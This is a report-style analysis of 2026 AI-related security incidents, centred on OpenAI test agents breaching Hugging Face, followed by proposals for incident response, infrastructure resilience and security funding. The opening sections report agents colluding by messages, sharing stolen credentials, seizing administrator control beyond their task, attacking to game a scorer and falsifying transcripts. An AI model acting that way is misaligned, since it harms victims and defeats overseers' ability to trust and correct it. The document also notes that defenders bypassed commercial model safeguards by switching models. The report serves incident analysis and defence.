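
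Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to separate real signals from noise, had flagged the intrusion. The company announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, but safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands, so they switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Incident responders therefore need trusted access to commercial models, or a capable model of their own, before an attack begins.

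OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led its responders to a hacking test in which agents were passing each other notes, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the tests two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

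The staff had handled this mostly as a compromised server, a problem security teams know how to fix. A model behaviour researcher might have worried more that the agents were cooperating without permission, which rebuilding the server would not address. OpenAI has since concluded that such cases can require alignment, safety and security specialists to work together.

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch for three days before they realised they were investigating the same incident. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI stopped the tests because of an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI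 server name during its investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

By 17 July, OpenAI's agents had been posting Hugging Face's credentials in their messages for a week, so OpenAI could probably have found the connection that day by searching the messages for Hugging Face's name. Two days later, agents running on another unreleased model used keys left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator control of OpenAI's internal service. Companies could routinely check for such connections by exchanging hashes of stolen access keys and looking for matches, without revealing the keys to each other. This is safe for long random keys but not for ordinary passwords, because anyone can hash a list of likely guesses and look for matches.

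### Who investigated what

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's first account as the victim's view. That account detailed the attacker's actions but not the reasons for them. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be cautiously mapping what it could do. That was a reasonable inference from the logs, but nobody could confirm it without seeing the agents' reasoning.

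OpenAI had that reasoning and gave access to two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They studied the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. The table shows where the answers to the main questions came from.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines did the intruder reach, and what did it copy? | Server and network logs | Hugging Face, later also OpenAI |
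| Whose intruder was it? | Stolen credentials found by both companies | Hugging Face and OpenAI together |
| How many agents took part, and how did they divide the work? | The agents' messages and transcripts | OpenAI and METR |
| Why did they attack? | The agents' written reasoning | OpenAI and METR |
| Did they falsify their records? | Transcripts, checked against independent logs | OpenAI and METR, with help from victims |
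| How did training produce this behaviour? | Training records | OpenAI alone |

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They already knew how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

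METR's explanation fits the evidence better than the simpler motive given in OpenAI's report, that the agents wanted to find the solutions online. Stolen solutions are little use to an agent that is convinced its task has none. OpenAI's own figures also support METR's explanation. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Hiding the answers better would protect against theft, but it wouldn't stop agents with impossible tasks from attacking whatever they think will help them.

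The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most joined anyway because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. A network log can't show what the agents recognised or why they joined. Their behaviour suggests that telling agents what is out of bounds will not be enough. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise warned that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

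The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts by appearing to run one command while running another. All the cases METR found were small tests, apparently aimed at the scorer and not at people, but a more thorough forgery would have been harder to spot. The victim's logs are a valuable check because the agent's developer doesn't keep them. Investigators can compare the commands in a transcript with what reached the victim's systems.

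OpenAI set limits on the METR investigation. It chose the dates, agreed on seven questions and could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and they wrote that the report mentions every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admitted they were conscious of not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They couldn't run new tests on the research model that did most of the attacking.

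Their findings on scale and motive are still convincing, because they saw most of the agents' messages and reasoning. But the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR wants future inquiries to cover both, according to The Decoder, and accepts that this could take months. OpenAI's own review, which no outsider has checked, found that the company had sometimes rewarded models for cheating during training, and that the cheating increased over the relevant training runs.

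### The cost of late notice in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

During those months the portal's operators had no reason to change credentials, look for copied data or repair the weakness. Evidence is also lost during a delay, because many organisations delete detailed logs after 90 days to save money. Under such a policy, records from 10 June would be deleted on 8 September, perhaps before anybody knew they mattered.

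How to prevent a repeat depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. If it knew in June or July, the remedy is a notification deadline. If it learned of the breach only while reviewing old records, a deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped, and the remedy is to monitor agents as they work. After any serious incident, developers should also search earlier runs for similar behaviour and tell every victim they find.

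### A joint response procedure

The procedure in the table would work for both hostile use by people and hostile autonomous action. The time limits are proposals. Reports of flaws that haven't yet harmed anyone can go through the ordinary disclosure channels instead.

| Step | Who leads | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Whoever sees it first, with security and model-behaviour specialists both on call | 15 minutes to reach a person after a serious alert |
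| Stop the agent or account | The developer, while the victim blocks access | 1 hour after a credible alert |
| Preserve both kinds of logs | The victim for network records, the developer for model records | Before any clean-up, and within 24 hours |
| Notify victims | The developer, or the victim if it finds the attack first | 24 hours after evidence of a break-in |
| Warn other developers and defenders | The developer, through the Frontier Model Forum and a national response team | 72 hours |
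| Publish | Victim and developer together, with outside investigators for the agents' behaviour | Basic facts in 7 days, full report in 90 |

Detection needs the widest mix of skills. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the system after studying that incident, so the system may do less well on the next one.

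The person on call needs the authority to stop an agent without first proving it is dangerous. Stopping a test wastes some computing time, while an agent left running can reach another company's systems. OpenAI is building a system that will end a test automatically if staff don't answer an alert. A paying customer may be an authorised tester, so the developer can suspend the risky activity first and review the account before closing it.

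After stopping an agent, the developer should save the prompts, reasoning, tool records and exact model version, and keep a working copy of the model in isolation so that investigators can test it. They could then give it a solvable version of the same task to see whether it still tries to cheat. The developer also has to remove any keys and notes the agent left behind, because other agents may find them.

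Developers may hesitate to notify a victim before they are certain. An early warning is worthwhile when

$$pL > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent really got in, $L$ is the loss that a warning would prevent, and $c$ is the cost of a false alarm. If checking the logs and replacing credentials costs $20,000, and a warning could prevent a loss of $1 million, any chance above 2% justifies it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, which meets the proposed limit.

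Existing reporting deadlines mostly apply to victims notifying regulators. EU data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and the EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of important services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. A 2022 US law sets a 72-hour limit for operators of critical infrastructure, but it binds them only through a rule from the agency CISA. None of these laws clearly requires an AI developer to tell an organisation that the developer's AI agent has broken into its systems.

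California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law's definition of such an incident mostly involves death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Requiring developers to notify the victim directly within 24 hours would cover such cases.

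A warning to other developers can leave out the working exploit. They mainly need to know which conditions led to the behaviour, so they can check their own tests for them. In this case, the conditions included impossible tasks, very long runs and a shared service where agents could leave messages.

It makes sense to publish incident findings in two stages because security forensics is faster than the study of agents' reasoning. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, came out on 27 July, a month before METR's findings on motive. The first report should include indicators of compromise, which Anthropic's espionage report lacked. The second should explain the agents' behaviour. The developer should let outside investigators choose their own questions and publish without its approval, but keep a narrow right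 to remove dangerous details and trade secrets.

Companies may resist publishing so much, especially now that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CISA 2015 doesn't prevent a company's own public report from being used against it. A fixed deadline would help, because a company that has to publish within 90 days gains much less by waiting to see whether anyone finds out.

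## Building infrastructure that keeps working under attack

A water plant or a hospital has to keep running while investigators work out who or what attacked it. Resilience is a system's ability to keep performing its essential functions during an attack, recover quickly and adapt afterwards. Cybersecurity and AI safety researchers can work on resilience together even when they disagree about the attacker, because many of the same measures help against criminals, AI agents and accidents.

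### From accident research to computer security

Resilience engineering came out of research on accidents in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Two of its founders, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, thought safety researchers paid too much attention to failures and too little to why dangerous work usually goes well. People constantly make up for absent colleagues, faulty equipment and instructions that don't fit the situation. Hollnagel argued that an organisation must be able to respond to events, monitor what might become a problem, learn from experience and anticipate changes.

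Woods studied what happens when events go beyond anything a system's designers planned for. A brittle system works well until that point and then collapses, while a resilient one can extend its capacity to cope. A hospital emergency department with twice as many patients as beds can call in off-duty staff and treat people in the corridors, provided there are staff to call. Such spare capacity is an easy target for budget cuts because it looks like waste in an ordinary year.

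The US standards institute NIST has adapted the idea to computer systems. In *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues set the goals of anticipating, withstanding, recovering from and adapting to attacks and other trouble. A water utility could anticipate an attack by practising for the loss of its control computers, and withstand one by running the pumps by hand. It would recover by reloading the controllers from clean copies, and adapt by removing the connection the attacker had used.

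NIST's approach to cyber resiliency assumes that an attacker is already inside the system or will be at some point, as Dark Reading's *NIST Cyber Resiliency Framework Extended to Include Critical Infrastructure Controls* explains. Planning therefore starts with what must keep working, such as the supply of clean water at adequate pressure. Prevention, by contrast, requires a guess about how attackers will try to get in. NIST's approach also covers faults and failures, so a security team worried about criminals and a researcher worried about stray AI agents can agree on the plan without agreeing on which threat is more likely.

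Unlike an accidental failure such as a broken sensor, an attack by a criminal or an AI agent might deliberately target the backups, so recovery equipment needs its own protection.

### The 2026 attacks on water systems

In the summer of 2026, attackers targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, at water utilities across the United States. They reached controllers that were open to the internet, changed the passwords to lock out operators and changed network addresses to disconnect the devices. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) reports that the attacks led to boil-water notices and forced utilities to operate manually for sustained periods. The targets included organisations with mature security programmes.

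CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later counted more than 100 targeted systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Reports came from at least 12 states. In the most common setup, the controller was connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA said that none of the attacks caused significant disruption, which is hard to reconcile with the boil-water notices unless CISA meant that the water kept flowing.

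In April the environmental regulator EPA (2026), with the FBI, CISA and the NSA, had already warned of Iranian-affiliated attacks on the sector's equipment. The National Rural Water Association's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* noted that the timing of the summer attacks fitted that campaign, but investigators had not yet attributed them. The method needed little skill and no AI, though a capable AI agent searching for exposed controllers could also have used it.

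The official advice in August was mostly about basic precautions. In an alert summarised in ACWA's *Federal Agencies Alert Water Systems to Protect Against Cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI and EPA told utilities to put controllers behind a secure gateway and firewall and to give each controller a strong, unique password. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* that CISA published a guide on 21 August to finding exposed devices before an attacker does.

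### Limiting how far an attack spreads

The gateway and firewall are a form of network separation. The utility divides its network into zones and allows only listed connections between them, so that someone who breaks into the billing office's email can't reach the pumps. The equipment is fairly cheap, but someone has to maintain the list, and engineers need extra steps to adjust a valve from home. Separation fails when people add unrecorded connections, such as a modem that a supplier installs for remote maintenance. Settings can also be wrong, as they were in AISI's hardened test network.

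Least privilege means giving each person or program only the rights its task requires. The utility's AI agent might be able to read every sensor and adjust pump speeds within a fixed range, but not change the chlorine dose or its own permissions. Staff have to work out what each job needs, and their mistakes will sometimes interrupt useful work. Least privilege can't stop an agent from doing harm with the rights it has. Agents can also combine their rights, as OpenAI's agents did when they shared stolen credentials, so testers should check what a group of agents could do together.

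Using different suppliers keeps one vulnerability from disabling everything. Suppose a utility has two pumping stations, and each brand of controller has a 10% chance of being disabled by an attack this year. If both stations use the same brand, and an attack on it disables both, the utility has a 10% chance of losing all its pumping. With two brands that fail independently, the chance falls to $0.1^2$, or 1%. But the chance of losing at least one station rises from 10% to 19%. The utility also needs two sets of spare parts and staff who know both systems. The two brands may also share a software library, and then their failures wouldn't be independent.

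### Recovering and running by hand

A backup lets a utility replace damaged programs and data, but only if the attacker can't reach it. In 2017, the destructive program NotPetya wiped the shipping company Maersk's computers. Andy Greenberg recounted in *Wired* (2018) that Maersk kept the records controlling who can log in to what on about 150 servers, which all copied from one another. NotPetya wiped every one except a server in Ghana that a power cut had knocked offline, and Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy. A utility can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a backup disconnected from its network.

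Someone also has to practise restoring the backup, because it can be incomplete or unreadable without anybody noticing. This mainly requires staff time. A backup may also contain the intruder's changes. If an intruder has been inside for 30 days and the utility keeps only two weeks of backups, every copy is suspect. Restoring a backup also can't undo the theft of data.

Manual operation keeps water flowing in the meantime. Operators read gauges, open valves and set doses themselves, as some utilities had to do in July. This requires equipment with manual controls and people who have practised using them. Keeping one operator at a plant at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four people working 40 hours each can cover. Many small utilities don't have four operators, so they need an agreement to borrow some from neighbouring utilities. Manual skills also fade as automation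 improves. If a reliable AI agent runs a utility's pumps for five years, the staff may no longer remember how to run them by hand.

### Memory-safe languages and machine-checked proofs

Suppliers can also remove whole classes of vulnerability before an attack. In older languages such as C, a programming mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers can often use this to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most of these mistakes by checking how a program uses memory. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code alone, which suggests that suppliers can get much of the benefit without an expensive rewrite. Memory-safe languages don't prevent other kinds of mistakes,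 such as leaving out a password check.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with another program checking each step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, which testing can't do for most software. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years.

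Proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert as another early success. It is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and its proof shows that the translation preserves the code's meaning.

AI models can now automate the hardest and slowest parts of writing proofs, according to *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an article by the formal verification firm Galois. That could make verification affordable for much more software.

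However little work a proof takes, it covers only the property someone chose to prove. The seL4 proof shows that the code meets its full specification, which is a much broader property than being free of memory errors. Ruling out memory errors is still valuable, because they are a common way into a system.

Deciding what to prove also takes human work. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, an account of a project on verified software, points out that someone normally has to understand each program and write a specification for it. This work grows in proportion to the number of programs, however quickly an AI model writes the proofs. Theorem's alternative is to write one specification generator for a whole class of tasks, such as translation from one language to another, where correctness means the same thing each time. The human work then stays constant as the number of tasks grows. It is less clear how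 this would work for a water utility's control software, where correct behaviour depends on the plant.

Tests of CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, show both the strength and the limits of proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran random programs through CompCert and other C compilers. They found errors in CompCert's unverified parts, but in its verified middle section they found none of the kinds of errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

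Galois argues that if AI makes verification easy, security may no longer depend on patching each new vulnerability before attackers exploit it. The firm stands to gain from this, but its argument is plausible for small, heavily used components. It doesn't apply to July's attacks on water systems, in which intruders got in through controllers that utilities had left open to the internet. Proving that the controllers' code met its specification wouldn't have kept them out if the specification allowed weak passwords.

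### Faster recovery or fewer break-ins

A utility with a limited budget has to choose between keeping attackers out and recovering faster. A simple model of its expected yearly loss is

$$E = A \times p \times h \times c$$

where $A$ is the number of attacks a year, $p$ is the chance that each succeeds, $h$ is the number of hours the system is down after a successful attack, and $c$ is the cost per hour. Suppose a utility faces four attacks a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and needs 72 hours to recover at a cost of $10,000 an hour. The numbers are invented for illustration.

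| | 4 attacks a year | 40 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $144,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Chance of success halved to 2.5% | $72,000 | $720,000 |
| Recovery cut from 72 hours to 8 | $16,000 | $160,000 |
| Both | $8,000 | $80,000 |

Recovery does better here mainly because it makes a ninefold cut, while prevention makes a twofold one. To match it, prevention would have to reduce an attack's chance of success from 5% to about 0.6%. Taking an exposed controller off the internet might achieve that and costs little, so it should come first.

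The number of attacks changes how much is worth spending, but not which measure is better. Faster recovery would save $128,000 with four attacks and $1.28 million with 40, so if it cost $300,000 a year, it would be worth the money only in the second case. Better AI models may also raise $p$, the attackers' chance of success. If a new model doubled $p$, it would cancel the benefit of having halved it, but recovery in eight hours would still cut the loss by a factor of nine.

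The model leaves out how the harm from an outage can change over time. Full storage tanks can prevent almost all harm in the first hours, while the third day may be very harmful. An attacker who changes a chemical dose can hurt people within minutes, so utilities need physical limits on the dose as well as quick recovery. The model also treats attacks as separate events, but AI agents could hit many utilities in the same week. If 30 of them rely on the same contractor, who needs eight hours at each, the last one waits ten days. Recovery plans should therefore include some steps that the utility's own staff can do.

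### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two critical vulnerabilities that became known as PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Both were memory errors in PHP's core, which is written in C.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer saw the first signs of one of the problems in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls this "a structural failure". AI-assisted audits then showed how serious the problem was. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying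 cause.

The foundation spent the next ten weeks preparing fixes and coordinating with others. On 20 October the vulnerabilities' catalogue numbers began circulating online. The foundation accused the software company Chainguard of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). The foundation brought the release of the patches forward to 21 October. Amazon found that somebody had tried the attack on one of its decoy servers four days earlier (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

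Many organisations chose to shut down or restrict their online services temporarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites. Closing makes sense when the hours lost are fewer than the length of the outage that staying open could cause, multiplied by the chance of that outage. A four-hour closure to avoid a 72-hour outage is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the outage is above about 6%, and the possibility of data theft lowers that threshold.

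Within a day, attackers made millions of attempts to exploit the PHP bug, according to Cloudflare. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites a 22 October scan that found more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million with the fix. Yet nobody had reported mass exploitation by late October.

Preparation deserves some of the credit. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, writes that the embargo got fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release. Operating systems also shuffle the locations of programs in memory, a long-standing defence that makes memory errors harder to exploit, and incident responders told Greig that this was slowing attackers down. Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026), at the cloud security company Wiz, report in *PHP2Shell* that the number of vulnerable, internet-facing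 machines in their data had fallen by about 67% by 27 October. Their figures can't distinguish machines that were patched from those that were switched off or cut off from the internet.

Luck probably mattered more in the first few days. An attack had to match the server's exact software version and setup, and other visitors' traffic could disrupt it. In *I want my Wednesday back*, Luitjes (2026) estimated that guessing the right combination for one moderately busy site could take several days. Nobody had planned this variety as a defence. According to the threat feed OffSeq, it didn't protect network appliances with identical software, because an exploit tuned to one would work on the others. A vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said its planners had expected attackers to move much faster. The security analyst Sanabria concluded that defenders "lucked out" because the flaws were hard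 to exploit, and warned that this might not last.

Later events support the warning. Tsai logged a confirmed takeover of a decoy server and quoted the security company Dream, which found evidence on 25 October of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a second vulnerability. In November PHP patched seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same route.

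On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The emergency measures seem justified given what people knew on 21 October. But the outcome is weak evidence that the internet could withstand an easily exploited PHP flaw, because about 98% of the services in that scan were still running affected versions a day after the patches came out.

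### A joint exercise

A utility can learn much of this before an attack by running a joint exercise. Its operators would face an attack on a copy of their control system while experienced staff kept the real plant running. The scenario could begin with the utility's AI agent lowering the water pressure at night. The organisers would secretly choose the cause: a criminal with a stolen password, a faulty sensor, or the agent following an instruction to save energy. The operators would have to keep the water safe before they knew the cause.

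Plant operators would decide when to switch to manual control, and the IT contractor would isolate machines and restore backups. Some AI researchers would run the attacking or misbehaving agent. Others would join the defenders and interpret the agent's logs, but only when someone asked for help, as in a real incident. A referee would record the times and stop anything dangerous. Because the exercise would include active defenders, which AISI's cyber ranges lack, AI researchers would also learn how often defenders notice an agent's activity.

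The most useful measurements are how long the team takes to notice the problem, stop the agent, establish safe manual operation and restore the controllers from a backup. The organisers should also count the hours in which pressure or chlorine left the safe range, and check whether the team identified the right cause. Success rates are less reliable when they come from only a few attempts. If a team restores the system in all ten attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because a team that fails that often has about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$).

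The exercises held so far have mostly been discussions. In June 2024 CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to talk through a security incident involving an AI system, and it held a second exercise that September with the financial sector. The main published result was a January 2025 guide to sharing information about such incidents. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows whom to call or who may switch off an agent. Utilities also need practical drills, because talking through an incident can't show whether a backup works or whether three operators can run a plant by hand overnight.

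### What small operators can afford

A town with one water operator can't take several of these measures. It can't staff a plant around the clock, buy two brands of everything or verify its own software. AWWA (2026), the main US association of water utilities, told Congress that the sector is "historically under-resourced" compared with other critical infrastructure.

Software makers can pay for memory-safe code and proofs and spread the cost over thousands of customers. The measures that would have helped most in July are also among the cheapest. A town can take its controllers off the open internet, change the default passwords and keep a copy of each controller's program on a drive in a locked cupboard. The operator can spend a morning twice a year practising with the valves and write down the steps for whoever comes to help. CISA's guide to finding exposed devices would help with the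 first of these measures, and the Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* page directs utilities to an EPA technical assistance programme.

Neighbouring towns can share the rest of the work. Ten utilities could jointly hire one security specialist, agree to lend one another operators and take part in the same yearly exercise. They should assume that an attack might hit several of them at once, and decide in advance whose plant gets help first. Subsidies could pay for much of this, but small utilities can take simple steps, such as disconnecting a modem, without waiting for them.

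## Paying for joint work and handling conflicts of interest

Subsidies for small utilities, paid triage for maintainers and a clearinghouse for jailbreaks all need funding. The organisations with the most money often have little reason to provide it, because other people bear most of the losses from an attack.

### Why those who could prevent a breach don't pay

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, helped to found the economics of information security. It opens with disputes over cash machine withdrawals. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent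 less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well. Anderson later summarised the problem in *The Threat*, writing that things break when "Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure".

Security work can place a burden on outsiders, which economists call an externality. Hugging Face had to clean up after OpenAI's test. Bug reports can have the same effect on a smaller scale, because the finder gets the credit and the maintainer has to check the report. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Linux founder Linus Torvalds complained in May that the project's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs.

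Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon. Varian proposed charging the networks where the attack traffic starts, since they can press their users to install protection. The nearest equivalent today would be charging a developer whose AI agents attack somebody.

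### Ten firms and one library

Suppose ten firms rely on the same free software library that has a vulnerability. A fix costs 5, and each firm gains 2 once the fix exists. No firm will pay for it alone, because it would lose 3. Together, the firms would gain 20 for a cost of 5.

If the ten firms split the cost evenly, each pays 0.5 and ends up 1.5 ahead. But each would do better if the other nine paid, so each waits for the others, a problem known as free riding. A conditional pledge, under which firms pay only if at least eight sign, can help. If eight sign, each pays 0.625 and still ends up 1.375 ahead, even though the other two pay nothing.

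Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes security that depends on everyone's total effort, on the best single effort or on the weakest. In the first two cases, whoever has the highest benefit relative to cost does all the work. If one of the ten firms were a cloud company that gained 6, it would buy the fix itself. This is probably one reason a few large technology companies pay for so much open-source security. The cloud company would still not buy a fix that cost 7, although the ten firms together would gain 24.

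The answer changes if the firms share a network and an attacker who gets into one can reach them all. Now each firm has to install the fix itself, at a cost of 0.5, and nobody gains anything until all ten have done it. The total cost is still 5. If each of the other nine will install it with probability $q$, independently of the rest, a firm gains by paying only when

$$2q^9 > 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.86$$

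A firm that is 80% sure of each partner will therefore keep its money. Suppose one firm has no technical staff and would have to pay 3 to install the fix. It would gain only 2, so it won't install it, and all ten firms stay exposed. The other nine would each be 1.5 better off if it installed the fix, so it is in their own interest to cover the missing 1 between them, at about 0.11 each.

Real projects usually involve both problems. One good patch serves everybody, so a pooled fund should pay for writing it. Installing the patch is closer to the weakest-link case wherever organisations share networks or suppliers, so money for installation should go to the organisations that find it hardest.

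Varian also adds an attacker to the model. Let $c$ be the defender's cost per unit of effort and $v$ the value of keeping the system working, and let $d$ and $w$ be the attacker's cost and prize. If the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts, the attacker gives up when

$$\frac{c}{v} < \frac{d}{w}$$

and otherwise the defender has to go all out. AI lowers both $c$ and $d$. For a town with one water operator, $d$ may well fall faster, because the town has nobody to use the new tools. Subsidised staff and training are a way of bringing $c$ down as well.

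### What each party wants and where the money is

Frontier developers sell both models that can find vulnerabilities and tools for dealing with the consequences. Their warnings about powerful hacking models also advertise those models, although independent tests such as AISI's support many of the warnings.

Security vendors profit from alarm too, and their customers can't easily judge what they are buying. Anderson compares this to a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so mostly bad cars remain. Cyber ranges with active defenders could help if AI researchers ran them and published how each vendor's product performed.

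Open-source maintainers supply much of the software in use but receive little money for it. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist. Some maintainers, such as curl's, have a financial interest in selling support, but most users never pay anything.

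AI safety groups depend on a few donors for money and on developers for access to models. The field's largest individual donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Dependence on developers may be the more serious problem, because a group that annoys a developer can lose access to the models it studies. In September, citing The New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained to OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms of the Hugging Face audit and released data covering only one week. AI safety groups can also gain from alarm, since frightened donors give more.

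The table lists some of the main sources of money for defence. Zorz gives the two foundations' incomes, and Poireault gives the IBM figure. AWS describes the pooled money for Alpha-Omega, and OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the April grants.

| Source | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Project Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat) | $5 billion | Investment in open-source security for business customers |
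| OpenAI's support for defenders | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support |
| Linux Foundation | $292 million in 2024 | Yearly income, for all its work |
| Project Glasswing | $100 million | Credits for Anthropic's models |
| Alpha-Omega's new funding | $12.5 million | Money from AWS, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| OpenAI's April grants | $10 million | Credits for OpenAI's models |
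| Project Glasswing | $4 million | Donations |
| Apache Software Foundation | $2.4 million in 2024 | Yearly income |

Most of the large sums are investments in the giver's own business or discounts on its products. A credit probably costs the developer less than its list price and may also win the developer a customer.

Cybersecurity is a far larger field than AI safety. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that organisations would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026. If each of the AI safety field's roughly 1,100 full-time workers cost $200,000 a year, the field would spend about $220 million, or about a thousandth as much. The true figure could be several times higher, because frontier developers pay far more. Even so, splitting a joint project's costs equally would make little sense, and AI safety groups will mostly contribute people.

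### The August open letter

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. The signatories included banks and insurers as well as technology companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026).

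They ask every organisation to treat cyber defence as an emergency that outranks everything except critical operations and to fix its worst weaknesses first. Security companies should make AI tools usable by infrastructure operators and judge progress by how many organisations they protect and how quickly they contain attacks. Governments should pay for essential services that lack staff or budget and speed up trusted access. Frontier developers should offer model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, and make AI agents' identities traceable.

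These are sensible requests, but *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Sabin, 2026) points out that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and named no investments. In the earlier example, this is like all ten firms agreeing that somebody should fix the library without any of them offering to do it. Signing was free and could even help sales. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that 1Password linked the appeal to its existing products for AI agents.

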